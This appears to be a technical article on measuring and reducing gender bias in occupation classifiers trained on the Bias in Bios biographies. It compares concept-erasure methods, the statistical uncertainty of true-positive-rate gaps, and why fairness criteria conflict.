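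| Representation | Rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RMS gap before | RMS gap after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 | 0.894 | 0.670 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 | 0.896 | 0.425 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 | 0.883 | 0.470 |

With FastText and BERT, the gap roughly halved, but accuracy fell by more than five percentage points. The standard version of BERT represents a text with 768 numbers, and 300 rounds can remove up to 300 independent directions, so some information about people's work was probably lost too. With the bag of words, accuracy improved, and the researchers could see which words' weights had changed most. The top four were "ms", "mr", "his" and "her", though some words further down the list had no obvious connection with gender.

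*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) compares INLP with a method that uses two competing objectives to search for the directions that reveal the most about gender. Both methods reduced the RMS gap by a similar amount. But when the researchers started from a BERT model already trained to predict occupations, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only modestly, so the remaining gaps still mostly followed the occupations' gender balance.

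### Erasing gender in a single step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that hundreds of rounds are unnecessary if the aim is only to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average vectors for women and men are equal. With two genders, a method therefore has to remove only one direction.

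LEACE first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It then removes the direction in which the two averages differ and undoes the rescaling. The LEACE paper proves that this is the smallest change, measured by average squared distance, that makes the averages equal.

On BERT's representations of the biographies, LEACE reduced the RMS gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and the correlation from 0.867 to 0.392, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the altered vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the reduction. The new classifier presumably used other information in the vectors that predicted occupation better for one gender than for the other.

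A theorem in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) shows why a better linear eraser may not help here. If two methods remove the same directions but treat the rest of the vector differently, a linear occupation classifier refit without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes exactly the same predictions with either method, so the TPR gap is also the same. The theorem covers LEACE and several similar methods, but not INLP, which removes more directions.

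Holstege and colleagues' own method, SPLICE, removes the same direction as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the occupation. Its results can therefore differ from LEACE's only if the classifier is regularised or is not refitted. They tested SPLICE with regularisation on a task in which BERT had to distinguish professors from everyone else. SPLICE was more accurate than LEACE when gender and occupation were strongly linked in the training data, but they did not measure the TPR gap in this test.

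### Why equal averages do not guarantee equal rates

*Null It Out* warns that hiding gender from a linear classifier does not, in general, produce equality of opportunity. A small invented example shows that hiding gender can even create a true positive rate gap.

Suppose each biography is represented by an occupation number, which is +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and a gender number, which is +1 for women and −1 for men. A classifier that uses only the occupation number is always right and has no gap. But most of the women are nurses and most of the men are surgeons, so the average occupation number is −0.6 for women and +0.6 for men. A linear method that makes the average vectors equal has to remove the direction in which they differ. This leaves only the occupation number plus 0.6 times the gender number.

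| Group | People | Occupation number | Gender number | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | 20 | +1 | +1 | +1.6 |
| Male surgeons | 80 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Female nurses | 80 | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Male nurses | 20 | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |

The average is now zero for both women and men, so no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess. But male surgeons are much closer than female surgeons to the boundary at zero. If real biographies varied around these values, a classifier with that boundary would miss a larger share of male surgeons than of female surgeons, a gap that did not exist before the erasure.

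Training each gender classifier within one occupation, as the INLP researchers did, avoids this problem. Among surgeons, women and men differ only in the gender number, so the method would remove only that number. This may be one reason INLP had a smaller gap than LEACE after retraining (0.095 against 0.158), though INLP also removed far more information and the two teams' set-ups were not identical.

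Men and women in an occupation can have the same average score but different true positive rates, because the true positive rate depends on the share of people who score above a threshold. If every female surgeon scored 0.6, and half the male surgeons scored 0.2 and half 1.0, both averages would be 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would recognise all the women and half the men as surgeons.

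In reply, the researchers claim only that hiding gender tends to go with smaller gaps, as it did in their experiments. Anyone who uses such a method should therefore measure the gap afterwards rather than infer it from how well the method hides gender.

### Nonlinear erasure

A more flexible classifier can often detect information that a linear one cannot. Applying INLP to word embeddings reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still separated them with 85.0% accuracy.

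Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to remove this nonlinear information too. Their method, Obliviator, repeats two steps. First, it trains a small network to transform the vectors so that they depend less on gender but stay closely related to the original vectors and, if available, to the occupation labels. It measures dependence on gender with a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships. Second, it rearranges the result to make the useful information easier to reach in the next round.

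Obliviator reduced the RMS gap from 0.157 to 0.046 for BERT and from 0.152 to 0.066 for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, a language model with seven billion parameters. The two models' gaps were almost equal at the start, although DeepSeek is more than 60 times as large as BERT.

The resulting gap for BERT is smaller than any in the INLP or LEACE experiments, but Akbari and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy alongside these gaps, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. The erasure was probably also incomplete. If the vectors had contained no information about gender, the classifier would have assigned each occupation to the same share of women and men, but the average difference between those shares fell only from 0.020 to 0.015.

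Completely erasing gender information could conflict with equal true positive rates. About 5% of the men and 1% of the women in Bias in Bios are surgeons. If a classifier had to label the same share of each gender as surgeons, say 3%, it could identify at most three-fifths of the male surgeons but might identify all the female ones.

The newer *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports better occupation accuracy than *Obliviator* at about the same level of erasure. For the biographies, its main comparison plots how accurately classifiers can predict occupation against how accurately they can predict gender. It reports the RMS gap for a dataset of tweets.

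### Switching off features in a language model

Researchers have also begun to edit language models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a large set of "features", only a few of which are active for any given text. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as female pronouns.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a test that uses two occupations, professor and nurse. Researchers train a linear classifier on biographies in which gender and occupation are correlated, so it can learn to use gender as a shortcut. They identify the features related to gender, set them to zero, and measure the classifier's accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. If the classifier had relied on gender, its accuracy should improve.

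*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar procedure. For each of three language models, it reports occupation accuracy, how well a classifier can still predict gender, and worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and occupation, such as male nurses.

In this task, the accuracy for one combination is the same as its true positive rate, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest of four true positive rates and does not determine the gap. A worst-group accuracy of 80% could mean that all four rates are 80%, with no gap, or that the rates for nurses are 80% for men and 100% for women. Neither paper's test result can be compared with the RMS gaps for 28 occupations.

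### Does imbalance in the training data cause the gap?

*Null It Out* tested whether imbalance in the training data produces a gap by varying that imbalance, using tweets instead of biographies. The classifier predicted whether a tweet was happy or sad, and each tweet was in either African American English or Standard American English, a proxy for the writer's race.

The dataset always had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, and equal numbers in each dialect. Only the mix of dialects within each sentiment changed. In the most unbalanced version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English.

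| African American English among happy tweets | Accuracy | TPR gap | Accuracy after INLP | TPR gap after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

The gap more than doubled as the imbalance grew, which is good evidence that imbalance can cause a gap. Akbari and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, with the RMS gap rising from 0.136 to 0.382. But in the original experiment the gap was 0.19 even with balanced data, so imbalance was not the only cause. Happiness may have been harder to recognise in one dialect than in the other.

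Debiasing also reduced accuracy more when race and sentiment were more closely linked in the training data, because it is then harder to remove one and keep the other. INLP reduced accuracy by one percentage point with balanced data and by 17 with the 80% mix. When Akbari and colleagues used Obliviator to remove enough information that race could be guessed only 55% of the time, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5% with balanced data and from 72.4% to 57.8% with the 80% mix.

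Balancing the data has been less successful for biographies. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, removed biographies of the more common gender in each occupation before training BERT. They measured bias as the women's true positive rate divided by the men's, and this ratio stayed about the same however far they balanced the data.

The two results can both be right. Baksi and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns, which were BERT's easiest way to exploit an imbalance. The remaining gap may have come from differences in how women and men describe their work, or in the work itself, and balancing the numbers of women and men in the training data doesn't change either.

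### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

A model such as BERT first learns from a large collection of general text (pretraining) and then from labelled biographies (fine-tuning). A gap could come from either stage, which matters when deciding where to intervene.

Baksi and colleagues added random noise to BERT's word embeddings before fine-tuning it, and the bias in its occupation predictions hardly changed. They also measured how strongly the pretrained model associated each occupation with "she" or "he", using sentences such as "she works as a nurse". In a regression predicting the fine-tuned classifier's bias, each occupation's female share in the fine-tuning data had a larger coefficient than this association. They concluded that fine-tuning data explain most of the bias.

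The regression is weaker evidence than the experiment with noise. The two predictors have different units, so the sizes of their coefficients are not directly comparable. Both also reflect the same facts about society, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Baksi and colleagues then looked for words whose embeddings were close to those of "he" and "she", and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the bias for every occupation in the pretrained model. De-Arteaga and colleagues had concluded that there were too many gender-related words to delete them all, but deleting the most revealing ones evidently helps.

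The noise experiment seems to contradict the results with word embeddings, where a change made before training had a large effect on the gap. This may be because Baksi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT itself, so the model could adjust to the noise and pick up associations from the biographies. Prost and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed while they trained the rest of the network. Random noise also does not target gender, and a method that removed gender specifically might have a more lasting effect.

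### When a smaller gap means worse results for everyone

A gap can shrink because the lower true positive rate rises or because the higher one falls. If the gap for surgeons fell from 16.5 to 10 percentage points, the women's rate might have risen from 54.5% to 61%, the men's might have fallen from 71% to 64.5%, or both might have fallen, the men's by more. Critics use the term "levelling down" for narrowing a gap by lowering the higher rate.

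Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, looked for this effect in four methods. They tested INLP; a method based on equality of opportunity, which adjusts the predictions after training; decoupled classifiers, which use a separate classifier for each gender; and counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the training biographies with the gender words swapped. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

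| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap | TPR, women | TPR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.89 | 15.65 | 80.58 | 78.70 |
| Equality of opportunity | 72.81 | 11.98 | 73.35 | 71.41 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 79.87 | 15.61 | 80.57 | 78.67 |
| Data augmentation | 79.79 | 14.15 | 80.56 | 78.51 |
| INLP | 78.14 | 12.11 | 78.90 | 76.77 |

All four methods reduced the true positive rate for both genders. The two methods that reduced the gap most also lowered the rates most, by more than seven points for the equality of opportunity method and by nearly two for INLP.

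These overall rates don't show which gender lost out in a particular occupation. For example, women have the higher rate overall, but not among surgeons. Zhu and colleagues therefore also examined each occupation. INLP increased the gap in 14% of occupations, and each of the other methods increased it in 39%. In about half of the occupations, INLP reduced the true positive rate of the gender that already had the lower one.

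They propose that a debiasing method should shrink the gap substantially without making the group with the lower rate do worse than before. A stricter version also requires that the other group do no worse. None of the four methods met even the basic version in more than half of the occupations.

The stricter version may be too demanding. If a classifier recognises some male surgeons only because their biographies say "he", it will miss them once it stops using the pronoun, so it is hard to avoid lowering the true positive rate for men. This does not excuse a fall in the rate for female surgeons, whom the method was supposed to help.

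Some methods reduce the gap without a large loss of accuracy. Data augmentation reduced the RMS gap by 1.5 points and lowered the overall rates by less than 0.2 points. Strong debiasing of word embeddings lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, and INLP made the bag-of-words classifier more accurate. But overall accuracy can stay the same while the true positive rate for a small group falls, so a paper that reports a smaller gap should also give both genders' true positive rates in each occupation, before and after debiasing.

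## How much of a measured gap is sampling error

A test set contains only some of the biographies that a classifier might be given. If De-Arteaga and colleagues had put a different quarter of their dataset in the test set, the same classifier would have correctly classified a slightly different share of the female surgeons, and the gap would have changed. Statisticians call this chance variation sampling error. It could produce a gap of ten percentage points among rappers.

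Researchers often don't report sampling error. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) surveyed 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 reported a fairness metric without error bars. De-Arteaga and colleagues called the gaps that remained after scrubbing "significant" but gave no confidence intervals.

### The standard error of one gap

Let TPR be the true positive rate that a classifier would have on an unlimited supply of similar biographies. If the test set contains n of them, the measured rate varies around TPR with a variance of TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ n. The women and the men are separate samples, so the variance of the gap is the sum of the two:

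variance = TPR(women) × [1 − TPR(women)] ÷ n(women) + TPR(men) × [1 − TPR(men)] ÷ n(men).

The square root of this is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured gap. The table applies the formula to a test set containing a quarter of the dataset, assuming the same true rate for both genders.

| Occupation | Women tested | Men tested | Assumed TPR | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
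|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapper | 34 | 318 | 0.8 | 7.2 | ±14.1 |
| Dietitian | 924 | 72 | 0.8 | 4.9 | ±9.6 |
| Surgeon | 506 | 2,909 | 0.7 | 2.2 | ±4.3 |
| Nurse | 4,316 | 435 | 0.8 | 2.0 | ±3.9 |
| Professor | 13,360 | 16,262 | 0.8 | 0.5 | ±0.9 |

Most of the error comes from the rarer gender. For rappers, the 34 women account for 90% of the variance, so testing an unlimited number of men would only reduce the standard error from 7.2 to 6.9 points.

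De-Arteaga and colleagues measured true positive rates of 54.5% and 71% for surgeons. With those rates, the standard error of the gap is 2.4 points and the interval runs from −21.1 to −11.9 points, so chance in the test sample does not explain the gap.

Checking 28 occupations at once makes false alarms likely. Even if a classifier had no true gaps, at least one of 28 independent 95% intervals would exclude zero about 76% of the time. Dividing the 5% error rate by 28 corrects for this by widening each interval to about 3.1 standard errors on either side. The surgeons' gap is seven standard errors from zero, so even its wider interval excludes zero.

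### Why the RMS gap is too large on average

Errors in individual gaps can be positive or negative, but the RMS gap squares them. Suppose an occupation's true gap is g and the measured gap is g + e, where the error e averages zero and has variance σ². The measured gap squared is g² + 2ge + e². Over many test samples the middle term averages zero and the last one averages σ², so

average of (measured gap)² = (true gap)² + σ².

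The same happens in every occupation, so the square of the RMS gap is too large by the average of the 28 variances. Even a classifier with no true gaps would have a measured RMS gap above zero. Eshuijs and colleagues list the number of women and men in each occupation. If a quarter of them are in the test set and the underlying true positive rate is 0.8 for everyone, the measured RMS gap would typically be about 0.033.

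This floor rises as the test set shrinks. It would be about 0.10 with 10,000 test biographies and above 0.2 with 2,000, though the formula is only rough when a cell holds one or two people. Lin and colleagues used a reduced dataset with 2,000 test biographies for their Llama models.

On the full test set, the floor of 0.033 accounts for little of the large published gaps. Romanov and colleagues measured a gap of 0.173, and subtracting 0.033² from its square and taking the square root still gives 0.170. Sampling error matters more for the smaller gaps left after debiasing. If the Obliviator team used a test set of the usual size and the true positive rates were near 0.8, their gap of 0.046 for BERT would fall to about 0.032, and about half of the squared gap would be noise.

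Sampling error also weakens the measured correlation between the gaps and the occupations' gender balance, especially when the gaps are small. If a debiasing method shrank every true gap by the same proportion, until the RMS gap fell from 0.173 to 0.07, the measured correlation would drop from 0.85 to about 0.76. A reader might conclude that the remaining gaps followed gender balance less closely, although the true correlation had not changed.

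### Subtracting the noise

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied this problem for summaries of how much a model's performance varies across many groups, such as age groups or speakers of different languages. They proved that the variance of the measured rates, their mean absolute deviation and their largest deviation from the mean are all too high on average. In simulations, three other common summaries were also too high.

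To correct the measured variance, they estimate the sampling variance of each group's rate and subtract the average of these estimates. If the result is negative, they set it to zero, because a true variance cannot be negative.

Lum and colleagues do not discuss occupations or the RMS gap, so applying the correction here is an inference, but the algebra carries over. The variance of two rates is half the squared difference between them. With women and men as the only groups, their corrected variance is therefore exactly half of the squared gap minus its sampling variance. Averaging over occupations gives

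corrected RMS gap = √( max(0, average squared gap − average variance) ).

For the invented three-occupation classifier from earlier, the average squared gap is 0.0166 and the average variance is 0.0013. Subtracting the variance lowers the RMS gap from 0.129 to 0.124. The evaluator should set negative differences to zero only after averaging, because doing so for each occupation would keep the positive errors and discard the negative ones, which would push the score up again.

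The bootstrap, the usual way to calculate an interval, needs care with the RMS gap because it adds a second round of sampling error to the one already in the test set. The evaluator repeatedly draws a new sample from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. For the even classifier above, the redrawn RMS gaps would centre on about 0.047, further from the true gap than the original 0.033.

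Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both rounds. If p is the rate in a redrawn cell of n people, they subtract p(1 − p) × (2/n − 1/n²) for that cell. They tested this "double-corrected" estimate on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true variance.

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
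|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups performed alike, every interval without the second correction excluded the true disparity, which was zero. The same can happen with real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict income from American census records and compared its true positive rates across race and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated a definite disparity, but the double-corrected ones included zero.

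### Two hundred classifiers trained on samples of the biographies

Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, measured the instability on Bias in Bios. They drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies) and kept the share of each gender in each occupation the same as in the full dataset. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, on 70% of each sample and tested it on the other 30%. The 200 classifiers were 72% to 86% accurate.

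For each one, the team calculated the TPR gap and two other measures. The precision gap compares how often a predicted occupation is correct for women and for men. The group parity gap compares the share of all women whom the classifier assigns to an occupation with the share of all men.

Most of the TPR gaps for surgeons were negative, but some small samples gave positive gaps. Anyone with only one of those samples would have concluded that the classifier favoured female surgeons. The average gap was also unstable at 10,000 and 20,000 biographies.

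Sampling error in the test sets is enough to explain such reversals. A sample of 10,000 contains 51 female surgeons, about 15 of whom are in the test set. If the true gap were the −16.5 points that De-Arteaga and colleagues measured, the standard error would be about 14 points, and roughly one sample in nine would show a gap in favour of women. With 120,000 biographies, the standard error would be about four points and a reversal would be very rare.

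The training biographies changed along with the test biographies, so the experiment cannot show how much of the variation came from each. Jourdan and colleagues mostly describe the variation as an effect of training set size. They could have separated the two sources by testing all 200 classifiers on the same large test set.

Physicians are 49.5% female in the dataset, and the team expected either no gap or a gap against women. But all three measures favoured women, even in the largest samples.

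The team then neutralised the gender words. They replaced every first name with "Camille" and gave everybody's biography the same pronouns and titles, all female in one version and all male in another. The two versions did not differ significantly, but neutralising the words moved the TPR gap and the precision gap in opposite directions:

| Occupation | TPR gap after neutralising | Precision gap after neutralising |
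|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Smaller gap against women | Larger gap against women |
| Physician | Larger gap in favour of women | Smaller gap in favour of women |

Jourdan and colleagues explain that the classifiers now assigned more women to both occupations, which raised the true positive rate for women but lowered the precision. They present the fall in precision as a matter of definition, which is not quite right, because precision falls only if the added predictions are correct less often than the earlier ones. That is plausible here, since the added women would mostly be borderline cases. The two gaps also moved in opposite directions for 13 other occupations, including nurses, teachers and attorneys.

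These comparisons use averages over many classifiers, so they are more reliable than a comparison of two single runs. But they are less certain than they would be with 50 separate samples, because any two of the largest samples share about 31% of their biographies.

### Does a steadier measure help?

Jourdan and colleagues report a variance of about 0.01 for the group parity gap, compared with 0.1 for the TPR gap and 0.2 for the precision gap. These figures are probably standard deviations, because a variance of 0.1 would mean a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, which is too large for the gaps they plot. They recommend using group parity on small samples because it varies less.

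Part of this difference is only a matter of scale. Jourdan, Pons and colleagues' workshop version of the study, *Is a Fairness Metric Score Enough to Assess Discrimination Biases*, plots TPR gaps for surgeons from about −0.4 to 0.3, but group parity gaps only from about −0.04 to 0.

Group parity is also steadier because it has larger denominators. In the smallest samples, the women's group parity rate is based on the nearly 1,400 women in the test set, while their true positive rate is based on about 15 female surgeons. The sampling method also held most of the group parity gap constant. About 5% of the men and 1% of the women are surgeons in every sample, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would have a gap of about −4 points.

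A recruiter who wants to know whether the classifier overlooks female surgeons would learn little from that number, even if it is steady. Jourdan and colleagues qualify the advice in their limitations discussion, writing that the choice of metric may depend on what the metric means in a given application and that robustness does not replace that meaning. With a small sample, it is better to report the TPR gap with its wide interval.

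### Variation between training runs

A confidence interval for one classifier doesn't account for randomness in training. Training usually starts from a random seed, a number that determines things like the order in which the program reads the examples. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) discusses earlier findings that changing only the seed can alter fairness scores a great deal.

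Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, compared sampling error with variation from the random seed in speech recognition. They trained the same system six times, changing only the seed. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six runs, while the 95% interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide. The usual accuracy check did not reveal this variation, since error rates on familiar kinds of recordings differed by 0.04 points.

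Enlarging a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the sampling interval for the fairness score nine times narrower but hardly changed the variation between seeds.

The effect seems smaller for biographies, at least with simple classifiers. Eshuijs and colleagues trained small networks on fixed BERT representations and compared nine methods over five seeds each. The standard deviation of the RMS gap was between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. One method, which gives more weight in training to the rarer gender in each occupation, reduced the RMS gap from 16.4 to 7.1 points, far more than variation between seeds could explain. But three other methods had gaps of 8.4, 8.5 and 8.5 points, which are too close to rank.

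The standard deviation over seeds does not include sampling error either. All the runs used the same test biographies, so an unusual group of 34 female rappers could shift the results of every run in the same direction.

### A procedure for reporting the uncertainty

An evaluator can handle both kinds of chance with the predictions from a few training runs.

1. Choose a minimum cell size before looking at the results. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use the ordinary standard error formula only if each group has at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions. For a TPR gap, this means 30 recognised and 30 missed people of each gender. Female rappers fail this test, because at a rate of 0.8 the classifier would miss only about seven of the 34. The total size of a group can be misleading here. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning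 systems, singles out a group of 42 people because its small size makes the uncertainty matter most. The group's true positive rate depends only on those members who truly have the outcome, who may be far fewer than 42.

2. Give a confidence interval for every occupation. Above the minimum, the formula works well. Below it, the formula can give intervals that are far too narrow, especially when a rate is near zero or 100%. In one of Ferrara and colleagues' examples, for a different fairness measure, a group of two people got an interval just 1.2 points wide, and the bootstrap gave the same interval.

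They recommend a Bayesian interval for small groups. For the TPR gap, the evaluator draws a random rate for women from a beta distribution with parameters (recognised + 1, missed + 1), does the same for men, and subtracts the men's rate from the women's. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. If a classifier recognised 27 of 34 female rappers and 254 of 318 male ones, the interval would run from about −17 to +11 points.

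3. Compare the RMS gap with a permutation baseline. Keep all the predictions, shuffle the gender labels among the people in each occupation, and recalculate the RMS gap. A thousand shuffles show what chance alone would produce with these cell sizes. If the real RMS gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance in the test set is an unlikely explanation for all of it. The evaluator can then report the corrected RMS gap, with an interval from the double-corrected bootstrap.

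4. Train with several seeds and report their spread separately from the sampling error. Five is common, but the right number depends on the spread. Ginjala and colleagues estimated that detecting a given difference would take anywhere from one seed to 94, depending on the measure and the groups. They warn that these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude, since they come from six runs.

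5. Compare two classifiers on the same people. In a paired bootstrap, each redraw selects the same biographies for both classifiers, so sampling error that affects both largely cancels out. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) does this for each of five seeds and counts how many intervals for the difference include zero. A method that has a clearly smaller gap with only one seed out of five has not shown a reliable improvement.

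Occupations below the minimum should stay in the report. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups can further marginalise already marginalised people. The evaluator can list these occupations with their wide intervals and calculate the RMS gap with and without them. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, lets users set a minimum group size and gives a confidence interval for every result.

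Two of the methods that Eshuijs and colleagues tested failed to recognise anyone in two rare occupations. The true positive rate there is zero for both women and men, so the gap is zero, and the formula gives a standard error of zero too. Unless the true positive rates are reported with the gap, readers could mistake this failure for precise evidence that the classifier is fair.

A wide interval can also be a reason to get more data. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) lists collecting data among the possible responses to a measured gap, along with mitigating it, monitoring it or doing nothing. Bias in Bios has only 136 female rappers, but evaluators could test on all of them with cross-validation, by splitting the dataset into four parts, training four classifiers, and testing each on the part left out of its training. This would roughly halve the standard error for rappers, from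 7.2 to 3.6 points, although the result would describe the training method rather than any one of the four classifiers.

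## Other fairness measures applied to the same predictions

The true positive rate gap doesn't show which wrong labels people get when the classifier misses their occupation, or how much a recruiter can trust a label. Other measures do, and the same predictions can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. The table uses surgeons as an example.

| Measure | What it compares between women and men | Harm it tracks |
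|---|---|---|
| TPR gap | Of the actual surgeons, the share labelled "surgeon" | Recruiters overlook surgeons of one gender more often |
| False positive rate (FPR) gap | Of the people who are not surgeons, the share labelled "surgeon" | People of one gender more often get offers for work they don't do |
| Equalized odds, or separation | Of the people in each occupation, the share given each of the 28 labels | One gender suffers more from some particular kind of mistake |
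| Precision gap (predictive parity) | Of the people labelled "surgeon", the share who are surgeons | Recruiters learn to distrust the label for one gender |
| Group parity, or independence | Of all the people, the share labelled "surgeon" | One gender has less access to surgeons' jobs, whatever the reason |
| Total variation distance | The shares given each of the 28 labels, combined into one number | The classifier steers women and men towards different occupations |

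With 28 occupations, equalized odds is much stricter than equal true positive rates. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) defines it as a comparison between groups for every pair of true and predicted occupations. That makes 784 comparisons, of which only 28 are TPR gaps. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of surgeons of each gender, but labels the missed women as nurses and the missed men as physicians. The TPR gap for surgeons is zero, yet the classifier violates equalized odds, and if its predictions are used to recommend jobs, the women may be shown worse-paid ones.

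Precision also has a stricter version, called sufficiency. It requires that women and men given the same label have the same mix of true occupations, including the occupations of people the classifier labelled wrongly.

### Why the measures disagree

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women and 10,000 men, 100 of the women and 600 of the men are surgeons. A classifier correctly identifies 80% of the surgeons of each gender and wrongly labels 1% of everybody else as surgeons.

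| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons labelled "surgeon" | 80 of 100 | 480 of 600 | |
| Others labelled "surgeon" | 99 of 9,900 | 94 of 9,400 | |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.84 | −0.39 |
| Share labelled "surgeon" | 1.8% | 5.7% | −4.0 points |

The classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for women and men. But there are so few female surgeons that, among women, the 99 false positives outnumber the 80 true positives. More than half of the women it labels as surgeons are therefore not surgeons, compared with about one in six of the men. If a recruiter notices this and stops contacting women, the 80 real surgeons miss job opportunities, even though the classifier identifies the same share of female surgeons as male ones.

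The precision gap can be closed while keeping the TPRs equal. If the classifier wrongly labelled only 0.16% of women who are not surgeons as surgeons, instead of 1%, precision would be 0.84 for both genders. But men who are not surgeons would then be more than six times as likely as those women to be wrongly labelled as surgeons.

Group parity is harder to reach. To label as many women as men without changing the true positive rates, the classifier would have to label 494 other women as surgeons, and precision for women would fall to 0.14.

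### When the criteria cannot all hold

The conflict in this example is general. Chouldechova, who later co-wrote "Bias in Bios", studied it in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the program, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova showed that when these rates differ, equal precision forces some inequality in the error rates.

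The proof is one equation. If p is the share of a group that belongs to the occupation (its base rate), then

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × TPR.

If women and men have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The false positive rates must then differ whenever the base rates do. For the surgeons above, p ÷ (1 − p) is 0.010 for women and 0.064 for men, which explains the factor of six. The exception is a classifier that never makes a false positive, since both rates are then zero.

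So a classifier can have no TPR gap and no FPR gap, or no TPR gap and no precision gap, but in general it can't avoid all three gaps. Someone who cares mainly about surgeons the classifier misses can still ask for equal true positive rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probability scores instead of labels. They considered three conditions:

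- Calibration within groups: of the women who get a score of 0.7, 70% belong to the occupation, and the same is true of the men, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: women and men in the occupation have the same average score.
- Balance for the negative class: women and men outside the occupation have the same average score.

All three conditions can hold together only if the data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a better training method cannot avoid this limit. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which all three conditions can nearly hold only if one of those two cases nearly holds.

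How much the criteria conflict varies by occupation. The base rates for women and men are equal when an occupation's female share matches the whole dataset's, which is 46.1%. Professors (45.1%), painters (45.7%) and personal trainers (45.6%) are close to that share, so the criteria hardly conflict for them. The conflict is severe for nurses and surgeons.

Group parity conflicts even more directly with equalized odds. The share of a group labelled "surgeon" is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the share of the group who are surgeons. If women and men have the same TPR and FPR but different values of p, the labelled shares can match only if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier labels surgeons and non-surgeons "surgeon" equally often. Xian and Zhao note that, in general, only a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies both criteria exactly.

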